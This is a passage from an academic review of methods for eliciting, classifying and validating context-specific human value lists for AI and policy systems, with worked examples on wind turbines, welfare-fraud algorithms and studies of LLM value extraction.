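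Participants therefore play a role-playing game in which they act as themselves in a realistic imagined setting. A researcher, as game master, describes the setting, plays the other characters and works out the consequences of what the players do. In a game about welfare fraud, a player might learn that the algorithm has flagged a neighbour who once did her a favour. She would have to decide what to do and justify it to the other players, so the researcher would learn both what she chose and why.

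The researchers combine their own field notes with what players say about themselves and the notes and pictures players make. They arrange this material in tables that link each decision to the scenario and to the factors that influenced it, both inside and outside the game. GPT-4o then uses the tables, some background information and an anthropological framework to write a "moral profile" of each participant. The profile is a narrative from which a reader can infer values, not a list of them. Because the model only analyzes material that people have elicited, the games take as much of the researchers' time as before.

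To check the profiles, De Ninno and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire about new moral dilemmas in the same domain and compared their answers with the model's answers based on the participants' profiles. They also compared several configurations of the model and found that it did better when its instructions led it to connect a person's actions with their motives and knowledge of the domain.

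This is a better check than asking people whether they recognise themselves, because a vague and flattering profile wouldn't predict much. But the questionnaire may not reveal when a profile predicts the right choice for the wrong reason, since two people may want the same thing for different reasons, as with the nursing home visits. To get a list of values, someone would also have to read all the profiles and name the values that recur in them, which is the task Axies gives its annotators.

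### Values that Claude expressed

Models can process far more text than any group of annotators. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) started from 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude, the company's assistant, during one week in February 2025. A small Claude model first removed conversations about factual questions, such as whether some web code is valid, and kept the 308,210 that needed judgement, such as whether the user should change careers.

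A larger Claude model then named the values that the assistant had shown in each conversation, whether stated or implied. If a user complained that a job didn't match its description and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". Huang and colleagues define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response. This broad definition includes "clarity" and "thoroughness", which many people would call features of good work.

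To protect users' privacy, Huang and colleagues had models extract the values so that nobody read the conversations, and they discarded any value that came up in only one or a few of them. This is a reasonable precaution, but it makes the method worse at finding rare concerns than Axies, which is designed to find even a remark that only one resident made.

The result was 3,307 different values. Software turned the labels into vectors and sorted them with k-means clustering, which divides points into a chosen number of groups by how close together they are. The software first produced 266 small groups, then combined them into 26 larger ones and finally into five: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal. The researchers edited the names by hand. The lower levels often contain several specific forms of one general value, such as "patient autonomy" in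 healthcare, "team autonomy" at work and "learner autonomy" in education.

Huang and colleagues report that human reviewers found the extracted values accurate 98.8% of the time and confirmed 94% of the decisions about which conversations needed judgement. The first figure is less impressive than it sounds, because agreeing that "transparency" fits a conversation is much easier than coming up with the same word independently, and a reviewer who approves every label on a list can still miss a value that the list omits. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that a Claude model may be inclined to find helpfulness in another Claude model's answers, since Anthropic trained both to be helpful.

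A few values occurred almost everywhere, notably helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Others depended heavily on the task. To measure this, Huang and colleagues compared how often a value occurred in a task with how often it would occur by chance:

r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂))

O is the number of times the value occurred in that task, and E is the number expected by chance. p₁ is the value's share of all labels, and p₂ is the task's share. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 labels are "healthy boundaries" and 5% of all labels come from conversations about relationships. By chance, 10 "healthy boundaries" labels would come from those conversations. If 60 do, r = 50 / √(10 × 0.98 × 0.95), or about 16.4. Scores above 4.33 counted as significant, a strict threshold that allows for the large number of comparisons.

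"Healthy boundaries" was strongly associated with relationship advice, and "human agency" with discussions of technology ethics. "Historical accuracy" scored 24.55 for controversial historical events. A high score means that the link is unlikely to be due to chance, but in a sample this large, the value may still appear in only a small share of conversations about that task.

These are values that the assistant expressed, not necessarily the values that its users' settings require. Many of them fit under the aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that guide Claude's training, so they partly reflect what Anthropic intended. The catalogue also includes rare values such as "dominance" and "amorality", which Huang and colleagues used to find possible attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. If a ministry extracted values from its chatbot's logs, it would probably learn that the chatbot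 was professional and thorough, but not whether claimants wanted a human to hear their appeal. The ministry could make better use of the method by first making a value list with stakeholders and then checking whether the chatbot expressed the values on it.

Huang and colleagues also extracted 2,483 values from what users wrote, which is closer to value identification. The model recorded only values that users stated explicitly, and it found none in more than half of the conversations. The most common was "authenticity", at 3.8%. It came up most often in marketing, fiction and job applications or other career material, so some of these users may have wanted text that sounded authentic rather than a more authentic life, and a label of one or two words doesn't show which they meant. The people who receive the marketing are indirect stakeholders, and their values don't appear at all.

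### Values inferred from a person's own chats

Unlike the Claude users, the 20 participants in *AI and My Values* saw the values that the software attributed to them. They were in their twenties, came from the researchers' networks and described 15 cultural identities between them. Over about a month, each of them chatted with "Day", a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4 that behaved like a friend and whose instructions didn't mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages each, on topics such as work, games and dinner, and then spent up to two hours inspecting what a model had inferred about them.

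The 20 participants first explored maps of the topics the model had extracted from their chats, about 110 per person. Eighteen agreed that their map was accurate, and several noticed connections between parts of their lives that they hadn't made themselves. But many entries were just things they had talked about, such as cheap chicken recipes. Some complained that the map reflected what they happened to have mentioned. One, who had talked a lot about her job, pointed out that it was only part of her life.

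The model also predicted each participant's answers to Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. This tests how well it could estimate people's priorities among a fixed list of 19 values, not whether it could find values for a new list, but the errors are relevant to both tasks. On a six-point scale, its answers matched the participants' exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two sets of uniformly random answers would come within one point of each other 44% of the time. The correlation between the model's scores and the participants' was 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition.

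Each participant also compared two charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on the model's, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 preferred the chart based on their own answers. Some of the others had good reasons for choosing the model's chart. One realised that she had misread questions about leadership, and another thought that Korean respondents like her tended to choose the middle of the scale.

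People accepted an inference more readily if the model had connected several things they had said. One participant had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, and was impressed that the model also arrived at 5 based on his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans to study law. Another rated caring for nature 6 and was surprised that the model rated it 2, because he had talked about meditation and expected the model to connect the two.

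A third participant had also scored national security at 5. The model gave it a 2 because he didn't seem to think about it, although the subject had never come up in the chats. He could have objected that he might care about it without mentioning it, but after reading the explanation he decided that it was "really true". *AI and My Values* treats this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. He may have learned something about himself, but his agreement isn't independent confirmation of the model's score, because the explanation influenced him.

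A separate exercise in the study also shows that people's acceptance can be weak evidence of accuracy. A model answered personal and political questions on participants' behalf, and they rated how much the answers sounded like them. Answers based on their chats averaged about 4.9 out of 6, while those based on randomly chosen values still averaged about 3.6, partly because they were pleasant and general enough to suit almost anyone. The high approval figures for Moral Graph Elicitation would be easier to interpret if some of its participants had received a random card.

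Most participants were also uneasy about the idea, and 17 of the 20 worried about companies using this technology to build profiles of people's values. A public body that wanted to look for values in its chatbot's logs would need to take these concerns seriously, since people who ask it about their benefits haven't agreed to take part in a consultation.

### Four models reading the same comments

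A single model can produce a plausible list of values without any sign that another model would have produced a different one. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested for such differences using arguments instead of values. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium each classified 1,260 public comments on a proposed American rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept SNAP, the federal food assistance programme. For each comment, the models decided whether it supported or opposed the rule and named its main argument in a word or two.

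All four models recognised support and opposition well, with average accuracies between 93% and 96% on 150 comments that the researchers had classified themselves. But they named very different arguments. Averaged over five versions of the instructions, GPT-5.4 found 237 themes in the comments and Mistral Medium found 137. Changing the model made more difference than rewording the instructions.

Najera and colleagues then grouped labels with similar meanings so that differences in wording wouldn't count as disagreement. They also repeated the exercise with 17 fixed categories that nutrition experts had drawn up for an earlier study.

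| How the four models labelled a comment | Models chose the theme freely | Models used the fixed categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| They chose two themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| They chose three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| They disagreed about support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The 1.4% figure probably exaggerates the problem. It depends on how similar labels must be to be grouped together, and Najera and colleagues admit they had no principled way to set that threshold. "Healthy access" and "food access" would lead an official to much the same conclusion. Other differences matter more. For example, a convenience store worker objected that a minimum stock of perishable food would go to waste. Gemini labelled this comment "inventory waste", while the other three models' labels referred to the burden on small businesses. Someone making a value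 list might derive sustainability from the first label and fairness from the others.

The fixed categories made the models agree more often, but the models still matched the researchers' choice of category only 41% to 70% of the time. Mistral Medium scored lowest, although it had been the best at recognising support and opposition when it chose its own themes. An agency that picked its model by testing that easier task could therefore end up with the worst one for the harder task of assigning categories. Najera and colleagues also argue that fixed categories hide disagreement without resolving it, because a model may file a comment under one category when it makes two arguments.

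Agreement between models isn't a guarantee either, because they may all miss the same thing. In a smaller test, the four models and one human annotator labelled 40 comments, then revised their labels after seeing each other's. The annotator changed 21 labels, and nine of the new ones expressed an idea that none of the first-round labels contained. People may notice something that models don't, but the annotator wrote whole phrases while the models wrote a word or two, and longer labels can more easily look new. With only one annotator, the study also can't show whether four people would have disagreed less than the four models did.

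Najera and colleagues recommend keeping each model's labels separate and having people read the comments on which the models disagree. This would suit value identification well, and running a second model costs little. A municipality should also read a random sample of the other comments, in case every model has missed the same value.

None of these studies compares a value list made by a model with one that people made from the same material. The opinions behind the Axies lists would allow such a comparison, but those lists have been online since 2021 and a newer model may have seen them in training, so a new consultation would be safer. Two groups of residents and two unrelated models could each make a list from its comments. The two human lists would differ from each other, as the Axies lists did when one group named energy independence and the other didn't. A model's list would be cause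 for concern if it differed from both human lists by much more than they differed from each other, or if it lacked a value that both groups had listed.

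## What else a value list should be tested for

The Axies experiments measured clarity, agreement on where each value applies, and usefulness to two policy raters. A list that does well on all three can still leave out values that some people hold (coverage), and its values may have little connection with what people do (prediction). The people it describes may reject it (endorsement), and it may go out of date (stability).

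### Coverage

The usual test of coverage is saturation, which Axies annotators also use to decide when to stop reading. A reader takes the opinions in random batches and counts how many new values each batch adds. For example, someone might read three batches of 100 from a municipality's 3,000 comments on wind turbines.

| Comments read | New values | Values on the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–100 | 6 | 6 |
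| 101–200 | 2 | 8 |
| 201–300 | 0 | 8 |

The third batch suggests that the reader can stop, but how safe that is depends on how rare any missing values are. If a share p of all comments express a value, and the reader always recognises it, the chance of missing it in n random comments is roughly (1 − p)ⁿ. A reader of 300 comments has a 5% chance of missing a value that appears in one comment in 100, and a 55% chance of missing one that appears in one comment in 500. The reader has probably found the common values, but could easily have missed several rare ones.

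Counting the values that came up only once gives a rough idea of how much the list is missing. Suppose each comment expresses one value, and two of the eight values appeared in only one comment each. The chance that the next comment expresses an unlisted value is then about 2 in 300, by the Good–Turing estimate. At that rate, about 18 of the 2,700 unread comments would express an unlisted value.

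These calculations cover only people who commented. Suppose the municipality wrote to homeowners, and tenants never heard about the consultation. For a value that only tenants hold, p is zero, so the reader will miss it even after reading all 3,000 comments, and the count of new values will still level off. The municipality would have to interview tenants separately, and if ten interviews added two values, that would show the list was incomplete.

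In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore about their values and found that who takes part matters a good deal. Restricting a country's sample to one demographic group moved the estimated priorities further from the full sample's than random sampling did. On Schwartz's values, demographic groups within a culture differed almost as much as the cultures did (0.306 against 0.354 on the researchers' measure). Because the study measured how people weigh a fixed set of values, it doesn't show that the missing groups would have named different ones, though that seems likely where their circumstances differ.

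Saturation also comes sooner if the reader thinks in broad categories. Someone who files everything under "fairness" or "quality of life" may find nothing new after 50 comments, and a reader who has settled on eight values may start to see them everywhere. It is therefore worth having somebody else check an unread batch against the finished list and note any comment whose reason isn't on it. Yao and colleagues similarly had participants choose from an inventory of values for each question and let them add any that were missing.

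Liscio and colleagues compare saturation with deciding that inferred values are good enough to use, for instance in designing a policy. They would consider whether the results have levelled off, whether stakeholders accept them, and how much time and effort the process demands of people. They don't propose a threshold, and call finding one a significant research challenge.

### Prediction of behaviour

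If values motivate action, a good value list should help predict what people do. In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) tested whether values that people describe in their own words predict everyday behaviour better than Schwartz's questionnaire does. They recruited 767 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked each person to spend at least six minutes writing about the values that guided their life, and at least six minutes writing about everything they had done in the past week. Participants also completed Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, and the order of the tasks was random.

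Software then grouped words that tended to occur in the same essays, and Boyd and colleagues interpreted these groups as themes. They found 16 value themes, such as honesty and empathy, and 27 behaviour themes, such as chores, gaming and pet care. A person's score for a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it. The researchers counted a value as linked to a behaviour if it accounted for at least 1% of the variation in that behaviour theme (R² ≥ 0.01).

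The value themes from the essays were linked to 14 of the 27 behaviour themes, while Schwartz's ten values, measured by the survey, were linked to only six. Relaxation and meetings were the only behaviour themes that the survey predicted and the essays didn't. Boyd and colleagues conclude that asking people what is important to them is more informative than the survey.

This supports making lists from people's own words, but less strongly than 14 against six suggests. An R² of 0.01 is a correlation of 0.1, and most of the links were weak. The essays also had more chances to produce a link, because they had 16 themes and the survey had ten values. Some words counted towards both a value and a behaviour. "Child", for example, belongs to the value theme about raising a family and to the behaviour theme about family care, so a parent who used it in both essays would strengthen that link automatically.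 Finally, the study relied on what people wrote about their behaviour, which nobody observed, and someone who cleans the house every Saturday may not think it worth writing about.

In a second study, Boyd and colleagues counted the same value words in the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users. This time they removed the shared words from the behaviour themes. The value words again had many more links to behaviour than the survey scores, which were available for 1,260 of the users. But the value words and the behaviour words now came from the same updates, so some of the links may only reflect what people like to post about.

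One essay that Boyd and colleagues print shows how counting words can mislead. Its writer scored 5.95% on a theme called "growth", more than twice the average, and the researchers treat this person's high scores as signs of their guiding principles. The essay is 84 words long, so 5.95% is five words. All five are "life" or "live", which both belong to the growth theme and appear in phrases such as "a healthy and normal life". The writer may well care about personal growth, but the score isn't evidence of it.

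None of the studies discussed here has tried this test on a context-specific list. A municipality could ask residents to rate both the values on its energy list and Schwartz's values, and later check which ratings better predicted who joined an energy cooperative or objected to a planning application. It could identify these actions from public records rather than relying on what people remember or choose to mention.

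One study gives some reason to expect general values to do poorly. Yao and colleagues had participants fill in a 21-item Schwartz questionnaire and also rank the values behind their answers to concrete questions on subjects such as family and work. A language model then translated the ranked values into Schwartz's ten. For any two of the ten, the questionnaire predicted which one a person would rank higher about 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The translation probably added errors, and a stated ranking isn't behaviour, but a result this close to chance gives little basis for relying on general values.

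A value that doesn't predict people's choices may still belong on the list. If every resident wants a reliable electricity supply, supporters and opponents of turbines will rate it equally highly, and its correlation with their choices will be zero. A value may also fail to predict what people do because they have no opportunity to act on it. A benefit claimant who cares about a fair hearing can't ask for one if the ministry has no appeals procedure.

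### Endorsement

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Liscio and colleagues define verification as checking whether the steps of value inference work as intended, and validation as checking whether the result satisfies the people who use the system. A municipality could verify that its software presents the most similar values first and records every merger. If residents still said that "distrust" poorly described what they meant, the list would fail validation.

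Tzeng and Dignum define validation differently, as ensuring that a system's decisions align with human values or societal principles. The two definitions can lead to opposite verdicts when, for instance, most users are satisfied with a decision that discriminates against a few of them.

The simplest form of validation is to send people a draft list, but they may approve of it for reasons unrelated to their values. Approval can be very high. In Moral Graph Elicitation, about nine in ten participants felt well represented. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot response to another in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. That study covered chatbot responses rather than value lists, but a list could also win approval because it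 is well written.

A municipality could check for this by giving some residents the list with a common value removed and an invented one added, then comparing their approval with everyone else's.

The wording of the question also matters, because residents could read "Does this list look right?" as "Do you hold these values?" or "Do people here hold them?" If they read it the second way, their approval may reflect what they imagine their neighbours value. Yao and colleagues asked the two questions separately and got similar but not identical answers. They warn that people's picture of their community may favour its most visible norms and repeat stereotypes.

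A complaint is often more useful than approval if someone traces it to its cause. In an example from Liscio and colleagues, the values inferred for a citizen named Amber differ from society's. Suppose she voted to reopen small shops during the pandemic. The software inferred that she puts economic prosperity first, while health comes first in the collective ranking. Her software agent could check the three possible causes in order, because each step depends on the one before.

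| Possible cause | What the agent asks Amber | An answer that points to this cause | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The list | Whether any listed value explains her vote | She was thinking of a neighbour who talks to nobody except the baker, and no listed value covers this | Add a value such as human contact, and estimate everyone's ranking again |
| The estimate | Whether she voted as she did because of the economy | She was thinking of mental health, which is on the list | Correct her ranking, and look for similar mistakes in other people's |
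| The aggregation | Whether she accepts that her ranking differs from society's | She accepts her own ranking but not the collective one | Review how the system combines individual rankings |

(The questions and answers are invented.) Liscio and colleagues mention two faults that such an inquiry might uncover. The software may handle a minority language badly, or the aggregation may follow the majority when it should protect the people furthest from it. They insist that stakeholders take part in the repairs, rather than the system making them automatically. If Amber accepts the list, her ranking and the collective ranking, she disagrees with most people and nothing needs repair.

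Her answer about aggregation is the weakest evidence of the three, because she may mostly know people like herself. Complaints can also be strategic. A shopkeeper has a reason to insist that the economy matters more to him than the software estimates. Liscio and colleagues point out that a single false report can noticeably change the outcome if the aggregation is designed to protect the people furthest from the consensus.

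A value missing from everyone's ranking may cause no mismatch, so the agents should also ask the same questions of some people whose rankings match the collective one.

### Stability over time

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* describes value change on three timescales. The shortest comes from a change of context. A care robot may have to consider different values with a patient and with a nurse, and switch between them quickly. Over a longer period, people change their goals. Someone may join a social network for entertainment and later care more about their mental health. If the system keeps serving entertainment, it will no longer match what they value. Over decades or centuries, societies change how they practise a value. For example, people still understand honour but no longer fight duels over it.

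The social media user has changed the weight of a value, whereas the end of duelling changed what honour requires. In *Design for Value Change*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguishes five kinds of value change. New values can emerge, and existing ones can become relevant to a technology for the first time. People can also change how they prioritise a value, understand it, or translate it into rules and design requirements.

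These changes call for different revisions. If only the weights have changed, the municipality can keep its list and ask people for new rankings. If a value's meaning has changed, the municipality also needs a new definition, and the old rankings no longer apply because people were ranking something else. For example, the Dutch energy lists date from 2020, before Russia cut gas supplies to much of Europe. "Energy independence" may since have come to mean doing without Russian gas, rather than a village producing its own electricity. An official who updated the definition but kept the 2020 rankings would attribute to residents a view they never expressed.

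Tzeng and Dignum also warn that a concrete value that works today may become outdated. This is a drawback of context-specific lists, since a general value like security can still apply after an energy crisis without a new definition.

A good test for change over time would have one new group make a list from the old opinions and another list from new ones, ideally without knowing which opinions were older. Simply comparing a new list with the original is less reliable. The two Axies groups produced different lists from the same opinions, so a difference between a 2020 list and a 2026 list may come from the people who made them. None of the lists discussed here has been tested in either way.

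The policy questions would have to stay the same too. Yao and colleagues found that participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on questions about law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153). On questions about personal life choices, they gave self-direction much more weight than conformity (0.361 against 0.115). If the first consultation was about planning law and the second about heating one's own home, residents' values could appear to have changed when only the subject had.

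*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* calls for regular reassessment but leaves open how often, because each round takes up people's time and may intrude on their privacy. A municipality could reassess its list when a new law passes, a new group starts using the system, or a growing number of comments fit no listed value, rather than at fixed intervals. Revising the list is of little use unless the software is updated to match, and the review advises against letting a system become so embedded that nobody can change or replace it.

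A system can also change the values of the people who use it. The review discusses the fear of "moral deskilling", in which people lose moral abilities by relying on machines. After five years with a fraud algorithm, civil servants might stop naming professional judgement as a value because they rarely exercise it. If the ministry then removed that value from the list, the algorithm would seem to fit its users' values better, although the algorithm had caused the change.

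### Whether people ought to hold these values

A list could pass all four tests and still be a bad guide. Suppose most civil servants and residents think claimants from poor neighbourhoods deserve extra suspicion. A careful study could identify the value behind this attitude, use it to predict votes, win people's approval for the list and get the same result five years later. None of this would show that the fraud algorithm should act on that value.

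Manders-Huits (2010), in *What Values in Design?*, examined whether Value Sensitive Design is suited to bringing moral values into technology. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* draws on her work, and on work by Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren, to criticize the method for letting stakeholders' values lead the design without asking whether people ought to hold them. On this view, the method also cannot justify a trade-off between two values. Philosophers call it a naturalistic fallacy to treat a value as justified just because people hold it.

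The founders of Value Sensitive Design chose not to commit to one ethical theory. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* quotes their explanation that moral discourse is "rife with disagreement". That is understandable for a method meant for people with very different beliefs. But a designer who has to choose between catching fraud and protecting the innocent still needs some basis for the choice.

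One modest remedy is to separate moral values from other things people like. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* criticizes some authors for counting morning tea and a walk in the woods as values. It proposes asking explicitly which values are moral and treating the rest, such as cost and user satisfaction, only as factors in a trade-off. This would exclude morning tea but not suspicion of poor neighbourhoods, which people who hold it would probably call fairness to taxpayers. Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* goes further and requires designers to examine whether stakeholders' values are morally acceptable, as well as seeking social acceptance, which is all the endorsement test measures.

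Jacobs and Huldtgren want designers to add an explicit ethical theory, so that they can justify a value by more than the fact that people hold it, but don't insist on a particular theory. *Ethics and Values in Design*, a structured review, says this kind of proposal leaves the choice of theory to the designer. That is a weakness, because a designer who has already seen the value list can choose whichever theory supports it. Committing to a theory in writing before seeing the list would make this harder.

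*Capability Sensitive Design* responds by building on the capability approach, which judges social arrangements by what people are really able to do and be. For the fraud algorithm, a designer would ask whether claimants can contest an accusation in practice, even if nobody in the interviews mentioned appeals. An explicit theory can add values to a list as well as exclude them. It also makes the designers' moral views visible, which the same paper says Value Sensitive Design tends to obscure. But residents who reject the theory can still ask what gives the designers the right to apply it to them.

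In *Values as Hypotheses* (2015), JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves draw on the philosopher John Dewey to object to the idea that designers first identify values and then apply them. They treat a value as a hypothesis that helps people examine a situation and decide what to do, and that people may revise in light of what happens. A ministry could start from the hypothesis that fairness means the same risk threshold for everyone, and test it on old cases with known outcomes. If the threshold led to many more false accusations in one neighbourhood, the ministry would have a reason to revise its definition of fairness even if public opinion hadn't changed.

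This suits context-specific values well, since it treats their definitions as provisional. It still requires moral judgement, because someone has to decide that false accusations count against the hypothesis. Another official might look at the same results and conclude that the algorithm is efficient.

Both replies require someone to give reasons, which a value list could include. Next to the evidence that people hold a value, the list's makers could state why that value should guide the system and who decided that it should. For landscape preservation, this would take a sentence or two. For the suspicion of poor neighbourhoods, an official would still have to write and sign a justification, even if the evidence that people hold it filled several pages.

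## Working out how people rank the values on a list

A value list can settle a design choice only when its values favour the same option. If one site for a wind turbine would spoil the view and produce less electricity than another, a council that cares about landscape preservation and energy independence can reject it without knowing which value matters more. A site on the dike is harder to judge, because a turbine there might produce the most electricity but do the most damage to the view. The list includes both values but gives the council no reason to put either first.

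A ranking would help, but it may be too crude. A resident who puts landscape preservation first might still accept a turbine behind a barn if it powered the whole village. Weights can express this trade-off. Suppose the turbine on the dike scores −0.8 for landscape preservation and 0.6 for energy independence. A resident who gives the two values weights of 0.3 and 0.7 arrives at 0.3 × (−0.8) + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.18 and supports the turbine. Her neighbour, who agrees with the scores but gives the values weights of 0.6 and 0.4, arrives at −0.24 and opposes it.

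Few residents could state such weights if asked, so researchers try to infer priorities from what people choose and write. Software must first recognise which of the listed values each comment expresses, and any wrong labels carry over into value estimation and aggregation.

### Recognising listed values in a comment

Researchers usually score this kind of software, called a classifier, with the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of the classifier's labels that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct labels that the classifier found:

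F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose people attach "landscape preservation" to 20 of 100 comments. A classifier attaches it to 25 comments, 15 of which are among those 20. Its precision is 15/25, or 0.6, its recall is 15/20, or 0.75, and its F1 score is about 0.67. Accuracy would be misleading here, because a classifier that never used the label would be right about 80 comments even though its F1 score would be zero.

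Much of the earlier work on this task used Schwartz's values. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of 9,324 short arguments used in a 2023 research competition. It extended a 2022 collection of 5,270 arguments, 95% of which came from the United States. The new sources included a European Union consultation and a collection of Islamic religious texts. For each new argument, three crowd workers answered yes or no for each of 54 values, which the researchers grouped into 20 categories. A combination of language models won the competition, and a version of Llama 2 that the researchers trained on the arguments did about as well.

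A municipality can't simply apply such a classifier to its own comments. *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025) reports that carrying value classifiers over from one domain to another has had limited success. There are several likely reasons. A classifier trained on Schwartz's categories has no label for landscape preservation. Words also change meaning between domains. For example, Frisian residents use "horizon pollution" to mean turbines on the skyline. The frequency of each value varies too. In most of the competition's material, the most common category was concern for equality and justice, but arguments from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, often appealed to achievement and the security of society. A classifier trained on one mix of values will tend to make mistakes on another.

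The municipality could instead train a classifier on some of its own comments. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) did this with comments from the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.64 for five common values, and came close to that after training on about 30% of the comments. People would therefore have to label roughly a thousand comments by hand to get a classifier that still makes many mistakes.

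Language models can also label comments without training examples, if the instructions include the list of values. This saves most of the labelling work, but people still need to label some comments to test how well the model does, and they may disagree with each other.

### When readers disagree about the correct label

Dobrinoiu and colleagues asked five computer science students from Europe to label each of 50 comments from the energy consultation with any of Schwartz's values they thought it expressed. After the researchers grouped the labels into 20 categories, Fleiss' kappa was 0.0144, meaning the students agreed barely more than they would have by chance. They agreed much more on the topic of each comment, with a kappa of 0.51.

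The students' agreement on values was probably lower because they were told that the judgements were subjective and should reflect their own perspectives, and because they never met to settle their differences. Crowd workers in the competition's project agreed more, scoring 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Even so, the low kappa fits the Axies experiments, in which people found Schwartz's values hard to apply to opinions from the same consultation.

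Since the students saw such different values in the comments, Dobrinoiu and colleagues tried to predict each student's labels separately. They used Llama 3.1, a fairly small language model with 8 billion parameters. Given only the comment and the list of values, the model had an average F1 score of 0.217. The researchers then gave it the student's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic labels (hence "SEAT") for the same comment and others like it. With ten comments labelled in all four ways, the average rose to about 0.35. The highest score, 0.444, was for the student who knew most about theories of value. Examples with only one kind of label, such as emotion, didn't help on average.

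The improvement suggests that how someone reads a text in general is related to the values they see in it. The improvement would be hard to use in practice, though, because the model was given the student's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic labels for the same comment. Someone who has already recorded those could name the value in a few more seconds.

Disagreement also makes it unclear what an F1 score measures. Most projects reduce several people's labels to one "correct" label. The competition's organisers used a program to merge the crowd workers' answers, and an expert reviewed 727 arguments on which the workers had disagreed. This gives every classifier the same target, but the target may be only one of several reasonable readings. If two of three annotators think a comment about turbines expresses fairness and the third thinks it expresses landscape preservation, a classifier that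 agrees with the third is penalised for both a wrong label and a missing one. With a kappa near zero, the majority's label depends largely on who the annotators were, and a classifier that copied one student perfectly would score poorly against another's labels.

Software may be able to detect comments that people will read differently. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, give the example of an argument that a multi-party system "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One annotator linked it to universalism, and another to achievement and personal security. The researchers used the original answers of four crowd workers from the competition's material, focusing on eight common values. They counted an argument as subjective for a value if the four did not all agree.

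One approach to predicting disagreement was to imitate each crowd worker and see where the imitations differed. This gave F1 scores between 0.25 and 0.36, lower than the 0.51 for random guessing. Training a model to predict disagreement directly scored 0.65 to 0.80. The comparison somewhat favours the direct method, since the researchers could balance only its training data between disputed and undisputed arguments, but its scores are still high enough to be useful. Homayounirad and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for the disputed arguments, or having a discussion moderator ask participants what they mean.

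In a consultation, asking residents what they meant is the better remedy. A resident who writes a remark about turbines usually has some idea of whether she was expressing fairness, while readers may never agree on it, and even five who do agree could still be wrong.

### Estimating a person's priorities from choices and reasons

In the energy consultation, each resident divided 100 points among six policy options, and 876 of the 1,376 gave a reason for at least one choice. Another team of annotators had already derived 18 values from these reasons. To keep their demonstration manageable, Liscio and colleagues used only the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. In a real consultation, dropping the other 13 would exclude the views of people who cared mostly about them.

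To estimate priorities from choices, the researchers first linked values to options. They counted a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 reasons for that option expressed it. A value's score for one resident is then the total number of points that she gave to the options linked to it:

U(v) = Σ L(v, o) × c(o)

Here c(o) is the number of points she gave to option o, and L(v, o) is 1 if value v is linked to that option and 0 if it isn't. Her ranking orders the values by score.

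Suppose she gives 60 points to "inhabitants do it themselves" and 40 to generating energy on a large scale in a few places. The table uses the study's links for three of the five values.

| Value | Inhabitants do it themselves (60 points) | Large scale in a few places (40 points) | Score from choices | Score after her reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost-effectiveness | Linked | Linked | 100 | 40 |
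| Nature and landscape | Linked | Linked | 100 | 40 |
| Self-determination | Linked | Not linked | 60 | 60 |

Based on her choices alone, self-determination ranks last. But suppose she wrote that she made the first choice because villagers should decide for themselves, and the second because it would keep the rest of the landscape open, without mentioning money in either reason.

When choices and reasons conflict, Liscio and colleagues give priority to the reasons. They follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something partly means treating it as a consideration when deciding what to do. If a value influenced the participant's choice, it should therefore appear in her explanation. She gave self-determination as her reason for supporting the first option, so the method removes that option's links to the two higher-ranked values, which she didn't mention in explaining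 that choice. Each loses 60 points, which moves self-determination to the top. Cost-effectiveness and nature and landscape are still tied at 40. A tie-breaking rule puts nature and landscape second because she mentioned the landscape elsewhere but not the cost.

Another rule checks for conflicts between the reasons a person gives for different options. The researchers tested each rule separately and all three combined.

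Choices alone were a poor guide to how residents ranked the values in this consultation. Cost-effectiveness was linked to all six options, so it scored 100 for every resident, whatever they chose. A ranking based only on the points would therefore place it first, or tied for first, for everyone.

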